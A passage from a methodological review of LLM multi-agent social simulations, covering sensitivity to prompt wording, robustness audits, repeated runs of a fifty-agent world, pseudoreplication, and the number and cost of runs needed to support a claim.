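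Wording can also change how single agents behave. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied such agents in public-service scenarios. Over ten runs per wording, a Qwen agent wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording, and 100% with another.

The effect isn't always this large. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) paraphrased the prompts of simulated study participants in four tests. Paraphrasing moved scores by at most 13.3 points, and agent design mattered more in every test.

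### Does it matter in a society of a hundred agents?

A two-player game is an extreme case because each agent is half the society. In a large group, individual quirks might cancel out. Ye and colleagues' echo-chamber simulation is relevant to this objection because it has 100 agents.

Each agent has a short biography and a fixed opinion on regulating AI, from strong opposition to strong support. Over 15 rounds, an agent has a 30% chance of becoming active in each round. It then sees up to five recent posts from its neighbours in the network and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers sort the agents into opponents, neutrals and supporters, and measure the share $H$ of replies and reposts that stay within one camp. Because some of these would occur by chance, they also calculate the assortativity

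$$r = \frac{H - E}{1 - E}$$

where $E$ is the share expected if agents ignored each other's opinions. An $r$ of 0 means no preference for one's own camp, and 1 means that all interactions stay inside it.

The October paper tests the persona's layout and several other settings on all four models, this time with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The figures below are changes in $H$ in percentage points, with non-significant ones in parentheses.

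| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of bullets | −5.1 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +7.2 |
| Chance of being active 50% instead of 30% | +3.2 | +6.0 | +6.1 | +7.0 |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | (−1.1) | +3.9 | +3.8 | +5.8 |
| Feed of ten posts instead of five | (+0.6) | +1.2 | +0.9 | (+0.6) |

More activity strengthened the echo chamber on every model, and larger feeds strengthened it slightly. A prose layout weakened it on two models and strengthened it on the other two. A study on GPT-5.2 and one on DeepSeek could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the layout, both with statistically significant results.

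Using a large group doesn't average this effect away, because all 100 agents receive the same layout. On GPT-5.2, writing the persona as prose lowered $r$ by 0.194. In the May paper, moving from the least to the most clustered of three networks raised $r$ by 0.145, from 0.142 to 0.287. Reformatting the persona therefore had at least as large an effect as changing the network, though the two figures come from separate papers. On Claude and DeepSeek, the layout had no detectable effect on $r$. Opinions never change in this simulation, so it can't show whether wording would alter what a society comes to believe.

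### Changing the network

The three networks in the May paper differ in homophily, the tendency of like-minded agents to be connected. With GPT-5.2, $H$ was 46.2% in the least homophilous network and 54.2% and 53.8% in the others. Ye and colleagues treat 50% as the threshold for an echo chamber. But $r$ was positive even in the least homophilous network, so agents there also favoured their own camp.

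The researchers also changed which agents held the best-connected positions. $H$ was 75.9% when supporters of regulation held them and 69.0% when opponents did, with no significant difference in $r$. Giving these positions to one camp makes its members more frequent targets for all agents, which can raise $H$ without any stronger preference for like-minded agents.

All the hub networks had an $H$ of at least 69%, although they had the same number of connections per agent and the same range of homophily as the network that scored 54.2%. This gap of about 15 points is unexplained, and it is twice the gap between the hub conditions. If each condition used a single network, its thirty runs would give a very precise estimate for that network but would not show how a second network of the same type would behave.

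The two papers also report different results for GPT-5.2. In May, doubling the feed raised $r$ by 0.030 and more activity had no significant effect. In October, the feed's effect was 0.001 and more activity raised $r$ by 0.068. The October analysis used a different statistical test, which could explain why the activity result became significant, but not why the feed's effect fell almost to zero. The runs or their processing must also have changed, but neither paper explains how.

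### Which changes should leave a result alone

Ye and colleagues separate changes of design from changes of presentation, and also ask whether a change is relevant to the claim. A researcher who finds that echo chambers form only in homophilous networks has learned something about echo chambers, but if they form only when personas are written in bullet points, the result depends on the implementation.

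The boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes is sometimes unclear. The risk version of the Prisoner's Dilemma describes cooperating as "safer", but a cooperator can end up with nothing, while a defector always gets at least 1 point. If an agent believes this description, it has different information about the game, not just a different presentation of it. Ye and colleagues also class feed size as irrelevant to claims about echo chambers, though a real platform's designers would consider it highly relevant.

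*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying all payoffs by a constant affected cooperation differently depending on the prompt's language. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the objective differently, so the difference may not be due to language alone.

### An audit that matches checks to claims

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), which lists eight kinds of design change, such as changing the model, memory or number of agents, and five kinds of presentation change, such as changing the layout or the order of instructions. Stronger claims require more checks. A paper that only suggests a possibility should show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. A paper that explains why something happens should also vary the parts of the simulation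 that could provide another explanation, and policy advice needs the broadest audit.

Researchers first state the claim and decide which changes are relevant to it. Before looking at the results, they also choose which alternatives to test and decide what results would uphold the claim. They then report the effects and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. By this standard, "GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably" is sensitive to implementation. The claim that an echo chamber forms was limited in scope in May but inconclusive in October, because the researchers had not specified what would count as an echo chamber.

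An audit like this would catch the bullet-list effect but miss a hint that appears in every version of the prompt. It also doesn't cover errors in how researchers score the results. Changing one thing at a time misses combinations, such as a layout that matters only when agents have a long memory. Even with only two options for each of the 13 kinds of change, testing every combination would take 8,192 configurations per model.

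Researchers can look for combinations with less computation by sampling settings at random. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) chose seven settings at random for each of 595 simulated social networks with 64 to 4,096 agents. The choice of model had the most influence, but it explained only 9% of the variation in how much consensus changed. Some effects depended on the model or the number of agents, which a study of one configuration could not have revealed. The seven settings did not include prompt wording, but researchers could add it.

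### A format for reporting what the program did

An audit is hard to repeat without the exact original prompt. In November 2026, Downes and colleagues proposed ODD+LLM, which extends ODD, a standard format for describing simulations of interacting agents. ODD+LLM adds five blocks, covering the agent's memory and available actions, its persona, the model and its settings, each call to the model, and the checks on the results. For each call, researchers give the exact text and explain how the program inserts the history, turns the reply into an action, and handles an unreadable reply.

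In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the program retries once after an unreadable reply and counts a second failure as a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable replies would look less cooperative. This is unlikely to explain a 75-point drop, but the failure rate for each layout, which ODD+LLM requires researchers to report, would show whether it does.

Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations, including the original fishery and naming-game papers. The papers left 77% of the details about how their programs build prompts and handle replies at least partly unclear, and none fully specified its main call to the model. One person did all the scoring, so the percentage is approximate.

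Someone rebuilding the naming game could easily overlook its outside-observer wording. A standard place for this instruction would make that less likely, but the team hasn't yet tested whether the format helps people rebuild experiments.

ODD+LLM would also have recorded that GPT-5.2's persona was a bullet list, but it can't show that writing it as prose would have reversed the result. Its validation block only requires researchers to report whether they tested other wordings, and those who tried just one can complete the form by answering no.

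## One fifty-agent world repeated ten times

Alisch and colleagues ran one open-ended, fifty-agent world ten times and found that its overall statistics recurred much more reliably than the particular relationships in it. The published histories of Smallville and Emergence World are single runs, so they can't show what recurs. It is also less clear what should recur in an open-ended world, where agents have no task, than in a game with a definite outcome, such as whether a lake survives.

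Fifty agents communicate on three platforms. The plaza is a public feed where they post, comment, like and follow. The wire carries private messages, and the parlor hosts group workspaces. Each agent has a fixed persona from the public Nemotron-Personas collection and a memory that it writes itself. The agents have no goal, so they decide for themselves whether to talk, to whom and where. An earlier study of freely formed ties, *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025), rewarded agents for behaviour such as interacting with others and ran few replications.

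All ten worlds started from the same personas, empty memories and schedules. The researchers fixed no seeds and set the temperature to 0.6, so the worlds diverged through the model's random draws and the changes in timing that followed. They used the same weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the same serving software throughout, which ruled out the unannounced model updates that can spoil repeats on a commercial service. The ten worlds ran for about 700 hours in total.

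### Testing copies of the agents

An agent that fills in a personality questionnaire might remember the questions, mention them to a friend and so change the history the researchers want to observe. To avoid this, Alisch and colleagues saved each agent's complete state (persona, memory, conversation history and settings) at eleven checkpoints over 65 hours. They rebuilt the agents from these files outside the world and questioned only the copies while the originals carried on.

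*TerraLingua* (2026) describes another open-ended world and avoids interfering with it by having language models analyse the logs from outside. This is simpler than questioning a copy of an agent, but logs only contain what agents happened to do, whereas researchers can ask a copy anything.

The copies and the running worlds shared servers, so the separation isn't quite complete. The extra load could have affected rounding or the speed of replies. That would make the worlds a little more random, but it couldn't reveal the tests to the agents.

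Researchers can also use copies to experiment on the agents themselves. In a separate world, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave its memory to copies of twenty ordinary agents, and gave ordinary agents' memories to copies of the authoritarian one. They scored all of them on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

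| Persona | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Memory mattered about as much as persona in these tests. The agents have the same personas in all ten worlds but different memories, so by the last checkpoint an agent may be rather different from one world to the next. But all twenty swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, and a less extreme agent might have had less influence.

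The researchers also exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, and let the world continue for 24 hours. In a continuation without the swap, Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages. After the swap, she sent it none and started writing to the account that now had Leonard's memory. This suggests that a tie depends on what agents remember about each other, but the evidence comes from one continuation with the swap and one without.

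### Broad contact narrows to a few pairs

Two agents count as in contact during an hour if one messages the other, mentions the other or reads something the other wrote. Alisch and colleagues call a pair sustained once it has been in contact for seven hours in a row. They chose seven because by then the chance of another hour of contact had stopped rising.

Almost all the agents were in contact with others in the first hours. The average number of contacts then fell to a low level and stayed there in all ten worlds. On average, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs among a world's fifty agents became lasting, or 3.2 lasting partners per agent.

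Most conversations ended before reaching seven hours. Among pairs that were talking but had not yet reached that point, 57% fell silent in any given hour and 4% became lasting. A silent pair had a 1.4% chance per hour of resuming contact. A lasting pair had an 81% chance of continuing for another hour, and at that rate it would continue for only four or five hours past its seventh on average.

The researchers acknowledge that the narrowing may occur only in worlds without goals. Agents who needed each other's help with a task would have a reason to stay in touch with more partners.

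### How much variation counts as stable

The researchers summarised each world with 37 measures, such as the share of pairs in contact, the chance that a talking pair falls silent, and how well the emotions in an agent's reasoning predict its later behaviour. If a measure has a mean of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$ across the ten worlds, they count it as stable when

$$|\bar{x}| > 4.44 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{s}{|\bar{x}|} < 0.71$$

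The number 4.44 comes from a statistical test of whether the mean differs from zero, corrected for testing 31 measures. By this criterion, 32 of the 37 measures were stable.

The criterion is lenient. For a normally distributed measure that only just passed, a 95% prediction interval for an eleventh world would run from below zero to 2.7 times the average, which is too wide to be useful. Most measures varied much less. The median ratio of $s$ to $|\bar{x}|$ was 0.17, which gives an interval of about 40% either side of the average. Some measures also overlap, so the 32 passes are not all independent confirmations. For example, the small-world coefficient, which compares a network's clustering and path lengths with those of a random network, combines two other measures on the list.

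The five unstable measures, regional homophily and several assortativities, all concern whether connected agents resemble each other. All five averaged close to zero, which makes the stability test very hard to pass. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a measure that averages 0.50 passes easily, but one that averages 0.01 fails.

A society that shows almost no regional preference in ten worlds has behaved quite consistently, so the failures are better evidence that there was little homophily to measure than that homophily varied widely between worlds. The result also depends on how agents meet. Alisch and colleagues note that language-model agents strongly prefer similar partners in studies where they choose from a list of candidates with their attributes.

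### Whether the same pairs form again

Ten worlds could each have about 81 lasting pairs without having any in common. Some pairs would recur by chance, so the researchers compared the number of recurring pairs with the numbers expected under two chance models.

The first model gives every pair the same probability of becoming lasting. On average 6.6% of pairs did, so the expected number of pairs that are lasting in at least $m$ of ten worlds is

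$$1225 \times P\big(\text{Bin}(10,\ 0.066) \ge m\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that something with a 6.6% chance happens at least $m$ times in ten tries.

This model doesn't account for some agents being more sociable than others. Suppose the five gardeners form three lasting pairs in every world, all involving Ana, because she writes to everyone and the others rarely start a conversation. Her three partners are random, so she and Ben will be a lasting pair in seven or eight of ten worlds. The equal-probability model predicts only three, because it treats all ten possible pairs as equally likely to last. A researcher using that model would conclude that Ana and Ben have a special bond, even though Ana has no preference for him.

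The second model avoids this mistake by keeping each agent's number of lasting partners in each world and randomising only who those partners are. Ana still has three partners, so her expected rate of pairing with Ben matches the real one. A program randomises the network by repeatedly picking two lasting pairs, such as Ana–Ben and Chen–Dora, and swapping their partners to make Ana–Dora and Chen–Ben. In *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis*, Hobson, Silk and colleagues (2020) explain this kind of swap for researchers who study animals, and warn that chance models which don't preserve each individual's number of ties can produce false positives.

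The same concern appears in research on people. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) write in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* that researchers usually avoid equal-probability models because real networks tend to look highly structured by comparison. They trace the alternative to a 1938 study of 26 girls at a New York training school, who each named three preferred dining partners. Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings compared the girls' choices with seven random networks in which every girl also made three choices.

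The table shows how many pairs became lasting in several of the ten worlds, and how many each chance model predicts.

| Lasting in at least | Observed pairs | Equal probabilities | Sociability preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| 6 worlds | 2 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
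| 7 worlds | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in at least four worlds. That is more than six times as many as the equal-probability model predicts, but only 1.9 times as many as the stricter model predicts, so sociability explains much of the apparent effect. The remaining excess is unlikely to be luck, since the stricter model would produce 23 such pairs less than once in 400 tries. The counts for five, six and seven worlds also exceed the stricter model's predictions, but they add little evidence because they include some of the same pairs. The excess persisted when the researchers set the threshold for a lasting pair between five and ten hours, but disappeared at four.

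Of the 544 pairs that became lasting in at least one world, 370 did so in only one. The table implies that any two worlds shared an average of 8.8 lasting pairs, compared with 7.6 under the stricter model and 5.3 under equal probabilities. If someone predicted that the lasting pairs in one world would also be lasting in another, about 11% of the predictions would be right, compared with about 9% if only sociability mattered. So a few pairs do seem to have a real tendency to form, but one run is of very little use for predicting who will pair up in the next.

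The scaffold could also cause some of the recurrence. For example, if a platform listed agents in the same order in every world, some pairs would be more likely to meet each time, whatever their personas. Shuffling the order for each world would rule out this explanation. Hobson and colleagues caution that a chance model can mislead if it ignores such limits on who can meet.

### What happens at first contact

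Agents with similar personality-test results were no more likely than others to form lasting pairs, and similar persona texts raised the likelihood only slightly. The emotions and traits that agents expressed when they first met were better predictors. The researchers ran the messages through two other language models and scored 11 emotions and 241 traits, such as extroversion, from those models' internal activity. If two agents' profiles were similar and both unusually strong in the first two hours of contact, their hourly chance of becoming a lasting pair was 1.29 times the average for emotion profiles and 1.35 times for trait profiles. The average was only 4.2%, so the increase was between one and two percentage points.

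To test how well this predicts lasting pairs, the researchers trained simple statistical models on nine worlds and tested them on the tenth. Given one pair that became lasting and one that didn't, a model that used first-contact expression ranked the lasting pair higher 65% of the time. Models that instead used how much the pair talked in those two hours did so 75% of the time, and adding expression barely improved this. Expressing similar emotions may make agents talk more, or it may just be a sign that a conversation is going well.

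### Other models, personas and platforms

Alisch and colleagues also ran the world with three other collections of personas and three other models. The last two columns of the table show the first-contact effect as a multiple of each configuration's average, so 1 means no effect. Figures in parentheses do not differ significantly from 1, and configurations with only one world have too little data to test.

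| Configuration | Worlds | Lasting partners per agent | Share of lasting contact with top partner | Effect of emotions | Effect of traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3.2 | 58% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| PersonaHub personas | 5 | about 5 | 47% | 1.20 | (1.19) |
| Anthology personas | 5 | about 5 | 50% | 1.18 | (1.03) |
| Twin-2K-500 personas | 5 | 13 | 25% | (0.96) | (1.03) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% | (1.04) | (1.01) |
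| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% | 0.98 | 1.04 |

Gemini agents kept up contact with 39 of the 49 others, so even the narrowing to a few partners did not recur. Many of these ties may be superficial, because reading another agent's posts counts as contact and the researchers describe their engagement as shallow.

Switching to personas from Twin-2K-500, which draws on survey answers from real people, also led to larger cliques and about four times as many lasting partners. Giving the original agents only the plaza had a comparable effect, so changing the scaffold can alter the network about as much as replacing the personas.

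The original configuration was the only one in which particular pairs recurred more often than the stricter chance model predicts. In the Gemini world about 80% of all pairs were lasting, so nearly any pair would recur and recurrence is barely informative. Llama 4 Scout provides the best test, since its agents were about as selective as the original ones and the researchers ran ten worlds with it. Eleven pairs were lasting in at least three of those worlds, compared with the 21.4 predicted by the stricter model. The model also predicts 1.9 pairs that are lasting in four or more worlds, but there were none. If the effect were as large as the original one, about 3.7 such pairs would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%.

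The evidence from the other persona collections is weaker because each had only five worlds. The effect was usually undetectable in random sets of five of the original ten worlds too. But those sets still tended to have more recurring pairs than the stricter model predicts, whereas all three persona collections had fewer.

Pairs recurring less often than chance predicts is odd, because agents in one world can't know which pairs formed in another, so they can't be avoiding them. It may be because sociable agents in these configurations pair up with each other less often than the chance model predicts. The reverse could explain part of the excess in the original worlds. If sociable agents there preferred sociable partners in general, the same pairs would recur without any particular attraction between them. A third chance model that also preserved how often sociable agents pair up with each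 other could test these explanations.

The first-contact effect carried over to PersonaHub and Anthology only for emotions, and the evidence is not very convincing because both P-values are 0.03 with no correction for the number of tests. The effect also appeared in the one GLM-4.5-Air world, but the Scout results show why a single world is unreliable. The first Scout world gave a multiple of 1.39 for emotions, higher than the original configuration's average, and alone it would have suggested that the effect transfers to Scout. After nine more worlds, the average was 1.04.

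Single worlds with fewer platforms are just as hard to interpret. The multiple for emotions was 0.80 with only the plaza, 1.63 with the plaza and the wire, and 1.59 with the plaza and the parlor. The effect might depend on having somewhere to talk away from the public feed, or the three results might differ only by chance.

### What stability within one configuration establishes

If a measure is stable across ten worlds, its value is a property of that combination of model, personas and scaffold rather than an accident of one run. Researchers can then predict roughly what an eleventh world would look like and judge how large a difference must be to be meaningful. For example, the number of lasting pairs in the Scout worlds ranged from 31 to 97, with an average of 64. The original configuration's average of 81 falls well inside that range, so comparing one world of each would have done little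 to distinguish the two models on this measure.

A stable result doesn't show which part of the configuration produced it, and it may not hold when one part changes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* and found that stability isn't guaranteed either. They followed the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which separate groups of people chose from the same unknown songs. Each agent picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some worlds, but not others, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.

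When agents couldn't see the counts, two random halves of the population recommended almost the same songs. When they could, each song's share of the recommendations differed much more between the eight parallel worlds, for every model. A song's popularity among the first 30 of 720 agents usually predicted its later success better than its popularity among agents who saw no counts. So agents with consistent tastes can still produce different hits in different runs.

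Alisch and colleagues ran all ten worlds themselves, and another team would have difficulty reproducing them. The researchers offer their analysis scripts and the data behind their charts on request, but the platform that runs the worlds is proprietary. Another team would have to rebuild it from the description, and if their results differed, they would struggle to tell whether the original was wrong or the rebuilt platform had changed the outcome.

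## How many runs a claim needs and what they cost

Alisch and colleagues ran ten worlds with 500 agents in total, but those agents provide far fewer than 500 independent observations, because much of what the agents in one run do can stem from a single early quarrel, as with the crimes in Emergence World.

### Why fifty agents are not fifty observations

Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run. All the packets share one seed and one network layout, so the run provides only one independent observation.

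For agents, the size of the problem depends on the within-run correlation $r$, the share of the variation between agents that comes from differences between runs. At $r = 0$, two agents from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs. At $r = 1$, all the agents in a run give the same result. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between agents, the average over $m$ runs of $k$ agents has a variance of

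$$\frac{\sigma^2}{mk}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

An average over independent agents would be equally precise if their number were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Ten runs of fifty agents with $r = 0.2$ have an effective sample size of about 46 agents. A standard test on all 500 agents will give a margin of error 3.3 times too small.

Adding agents to each run barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 agents per run, it rises from 46 to 48, and it can never exceed $m/r$, which is 50 here. Doubling the number of runs instead raises it from 46 to 93.

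The value of $r$ depends on what the researcher measures. Once a naming-game group has agreed on a name, $r$ is 1 for the choice of name, and 24 agents count as one observation. $r$ may be close to zero for a habit that comes from the persona and that other agents don't affect. Researchers rarely know $r$ in advance and need several runs to estimate it. The safe procedure is to summarise each run by one number and compare runs, as Ye and colleagues did with thirty runs per condition.

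*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) also used thirty runs, each simulating thirty days on a Reddit-like forum, and compared them with thirty separate 30-day periods on Voat, a real forum. The simulated runs are independent of each other, but the Voat periods all come from one community's history, so by the same logic they count as a single run.

### What thirty rounds of conversation do to identical agents

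*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether conversation changes agents that start out as copies of each other. Eight agents on the same Qwen model form a committee that divides a budget among five areas, either for community grants or for a company's transition to AI. Their instructions and settings are identical except for a private briefing, which gives four of them somewhat different priorities from the other four.

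The agents talk for 30 rounds, paired with others who have the same briefing. Each agent takes a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after these rounds. The researchers add up how far its scores on five traits, each measured from 1 to 5, have moved.

| Between the two tests, agents | Runs per scenario | Average shift, grants | Average shift, company |
|---|---|---|---|
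| Talked for 30 rounds | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Reasoned alone for 30 rounds | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Did nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Agents that did nothing shifted a little because the model's answers vary at random. When the researchers repeated the tests at temperature zero, those agents answered identically both times, while agents that had talked still shifted by more than 1 point.

Conversation added about 0.9 points to the shift, or 0.18 points per trait. This change is small but unlikely to be due to chance in either scenario ($P$ = 0.0008 and 0.004). Agents that reasoned alone, with as many model calls, showed about three quarters of the same increase, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from the text an agent accumulates, whether or not another agent contributed to it.

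The full data set has 168 runs and includes five other models. With all five, agents that talked shifted more than agents that did nothing, by 0.09 to 3.13 points averaged over the two scenarios.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation. That is good advice, but the shift is poor evidence for it, because conversation could move every agent in every run by exactly one point and leave them as independent as before. The relevant quantity is $r$, which the researchers estimated at −0.08 and 0.03 in the groups that talked. The highest estimate, 0.13, came from agents that never met. With five to eight runs per condition, all these estimates are very uncertain, so the experiment can't show whether conversation made agents in the same run more alike.

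The reason to count runs is that an agent society is designed so that its members can influence each other, and nobody knows beforehand how much they will on a given measure.

One of the study's smaller experiments shows how much a P-value can depend on whether researchers count agents or runs. The team removed the module that summarises each agent's memories and compared three runs that included conversation with three that did not. In the grants scenario, treating the 24 agents in each condition as independent gives a P-value of 0.00000006, while comparing the runs gives 0.10. Zheng and colleagues rely on the second figure and describe the result as exploratory.

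### What a handful of runs can establish

The 0.10 is the lowest P-value that an exact two-sided test can give with three runs in each condition. The P-value is the fraction of the ways of dividing the six results into two groups of three that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Even if every result in one condition is higher than every result in the other, the observed division and its mirror image both count, which is 2 of the 20 possible divisions. The lowest possible P-value is 0.03 with four runs in each condition and 0.008 with five.

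For a success rate in one condition, a 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all $n$ runs succeed is $p^n$. The interval leaves out rates for which this chance is below 2.5%, so its lower limit is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Successful runs | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
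| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |

A researcher needs 36 successful runs in a row to claim that a society succeeds at least 90% of the time, and 368 to claim at least 99%.

The same arithmetic applies when an event never occurs in the observed runs. Ten runs without a theft are compatible with thefts in up to 31% of runs. The single crime-free Claude world in Emergence World is compatible with crime in up to 97.5% of such worlds.

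### Telling two success rates apart

Comparing two configurations takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. This chance is the power of the experiment. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

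The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For rates of 60% and 80%, the formula gives 79 runs per condition. The last column below assumes that each run costs $10.21, the price of one donor-game run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| True success rates | Runs per condition | Cost per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 20 | $204 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 | $807 |
| 60% and 70% | 354 | $3,614 |
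| 60% and 65% | 1,468 | $14,988 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula is approximate and tends to underestimate that number when it gives only a few runs.

For an average, such as a cooperation rate, the number of runs depends on the standard deviation $s$ between runs and the difference $d$ that the researcher wants to detect:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

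*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives figures for agents' benchmark scores that fit this formula. Detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. For the most consistent agent in the study, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough to detect a 1-point improvement.

Societies can vary much more from run to run. Runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the bullet-list persona on GPT-5.2 had a standard deviation of about 35 points. If other layouts varied as much, thirty runs of each would reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. Thirty runs were enough to detect the 76-point gap that Ye and colleagues found, but detecting a 10-point change would take 193 runs of each layout.

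### What the runs cost

The donor game was cheap to run. Vallinder and Hughes put the 2024 cost of one run at $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. At those prices, the five runs per model in their main experiment cost $86 in total, and 79 runs per model would have cost $1,359.

Curvo and colleagues, who paid the fees themselves, report that a year of the fishery cost $0.08 with DeepSeek-V3, $2.40 with GPT-4o and $6.60 with GPT-4-turbo in January 2025. At those prices, 79 runs would cost about $6, $190 and $521.

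Those prices are nearly two years old, but the amount of text gives a way to update them. Curvo and colleagues estimate that five agents use about 40,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per simulated month. If a provider charges $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ dollars per million tokens, a full year costs about

$$0.48\,c_{\text{in}} + 0.12\,c_{\text{out}}$$

At $3 for input and $15 for output, for example, a run would cost $3.24 and 79 runs would cost $256. The cost could be much higher for a model that reasons at length before answering, because that reasoning adds output tokens.

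The cost also depends on how the run turns out. Without the universalization line, GPT-3.5 agents emptied the lake immediately, and a run took a minute and a half. With it, the fishery survived and a run took almost twenty minutes. A team that budgets from a few early collapses may run out of money once its agents start to cooperate.

Time can limit the number of runs as much as money can. The first fishery reproduction took 70 compute hours with only three runs per setup. A DeepSeek-V3 run took 77 minutes on average, so 79 runs in sequence for a single condition would take over four days.

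The fifty-agent world is in a different price range. Its ten runs lasted about 700 hours in total and shared 32 H100 processors, which are high-end chips for running AI models. Alisch and colleagues staggered the runs so that some overlapped, and they don't report the total processor time. It would have been 2,240 processor-hours if all ten had run at once for 70 hours, and 22,400 if they had run one after another. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, ten runs of one configuration would cost between about $4,500 and $45,000, and seventy-nine runs would cost between about $35,000 and $354,000.

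### How robustness tests multiply the bill

These figures are for one model, one number of agents and one scaffold. Testing three options for each of these gives 27 configurations. Running the donor game 79 times in every configuration would cost $21,778 at the Claude price.

That estimate is still too low, because comparing 26 alternatives with the original at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm even if none of them had a real effect. Dividing the 5% threshold by 26 prevents most false alarms but raises the number of runs needed from 79 to 156 and the cost to about $43,000.

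Larger societies also cost more per run. In the donor game, each agent sees a record of fixed length, so doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the cost. In a group chat where every agent posts and receives every message, doubling the number roughly quadruples the amount of text the model has to process.

Changing one setting at a time requires only seven configurations and costs $5,646 with 79 runs each. Choosing settings at random, as in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, also saves money because every run then provides some evidence about every setting.

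More runs also can't replace more models. For a claim about language models in general, each model is one observation, just as each run is one observation for a claim about a single configuration. Persona layout, for example, had an enormous effect on GPT-5.2 and almost none on DeepSeek, so any number of runs on only one of them would give a misleading picture of language models in general.

### When the model changes or disappears

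The model may have changed by the time a researcher adds more runs. In the study of cloned agents, the DeepSeek runs with conversation used the model name "deepseek-chat", while the runs without conversation, added later, used "deepseek-v4-flash". Zheng and colleagues disclose the mismatch but can't resolve it because nobody recorded the exact versions. The difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the conversation or from the model.

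This affects the study's claim that the result extends to other models. All five models shifted in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Without DeepSeek, four models remain, and the probability rises to 6%.

Curvo and colleagues also used the name "deepseek-chat", in their case for DeepSeek-V3. The names they used for OpenAI's models include dates, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", so a later team can at least tell which version they meant. A team that requests "deepseek-chat" today can't be sure of getting the same version.

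A team can partly protect its results from unannounced model updates by alternating between runs with and without conversation, so that an update affects both conditions about equally. If the team finishes one condition before it starts the other, an update will look like an effect of the experiment.

Once a provider withdraws a model, the existing runs are all the evidence there will ever be about that configuration. A team with $807 to spend on the donor game would have to use a different model. It could learn whether the pattern carries over to that model, but not whether three successes in five was typical of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

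Open weights avoid both problems, provided someone keeps the files. Alisch and colleagues fixed the model and the serving software before running the first world by recording a digest, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. They ruled out OpenAI's GPT models for repeated runs partly because companies identify commercial models only by name. But researchers can't settle a claim about a commercial model by testing an open one.

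### Getting more evidence for the same money

Running two models equally often wastes money when their prices differ. Suppose the true success rates in the donor game were 80% for Claude and 60% for Gemini. Comparing them with 79 runs each would cost $814, while 36 runs of Claude and 400 of Gemini would give the same statistical power for $404.

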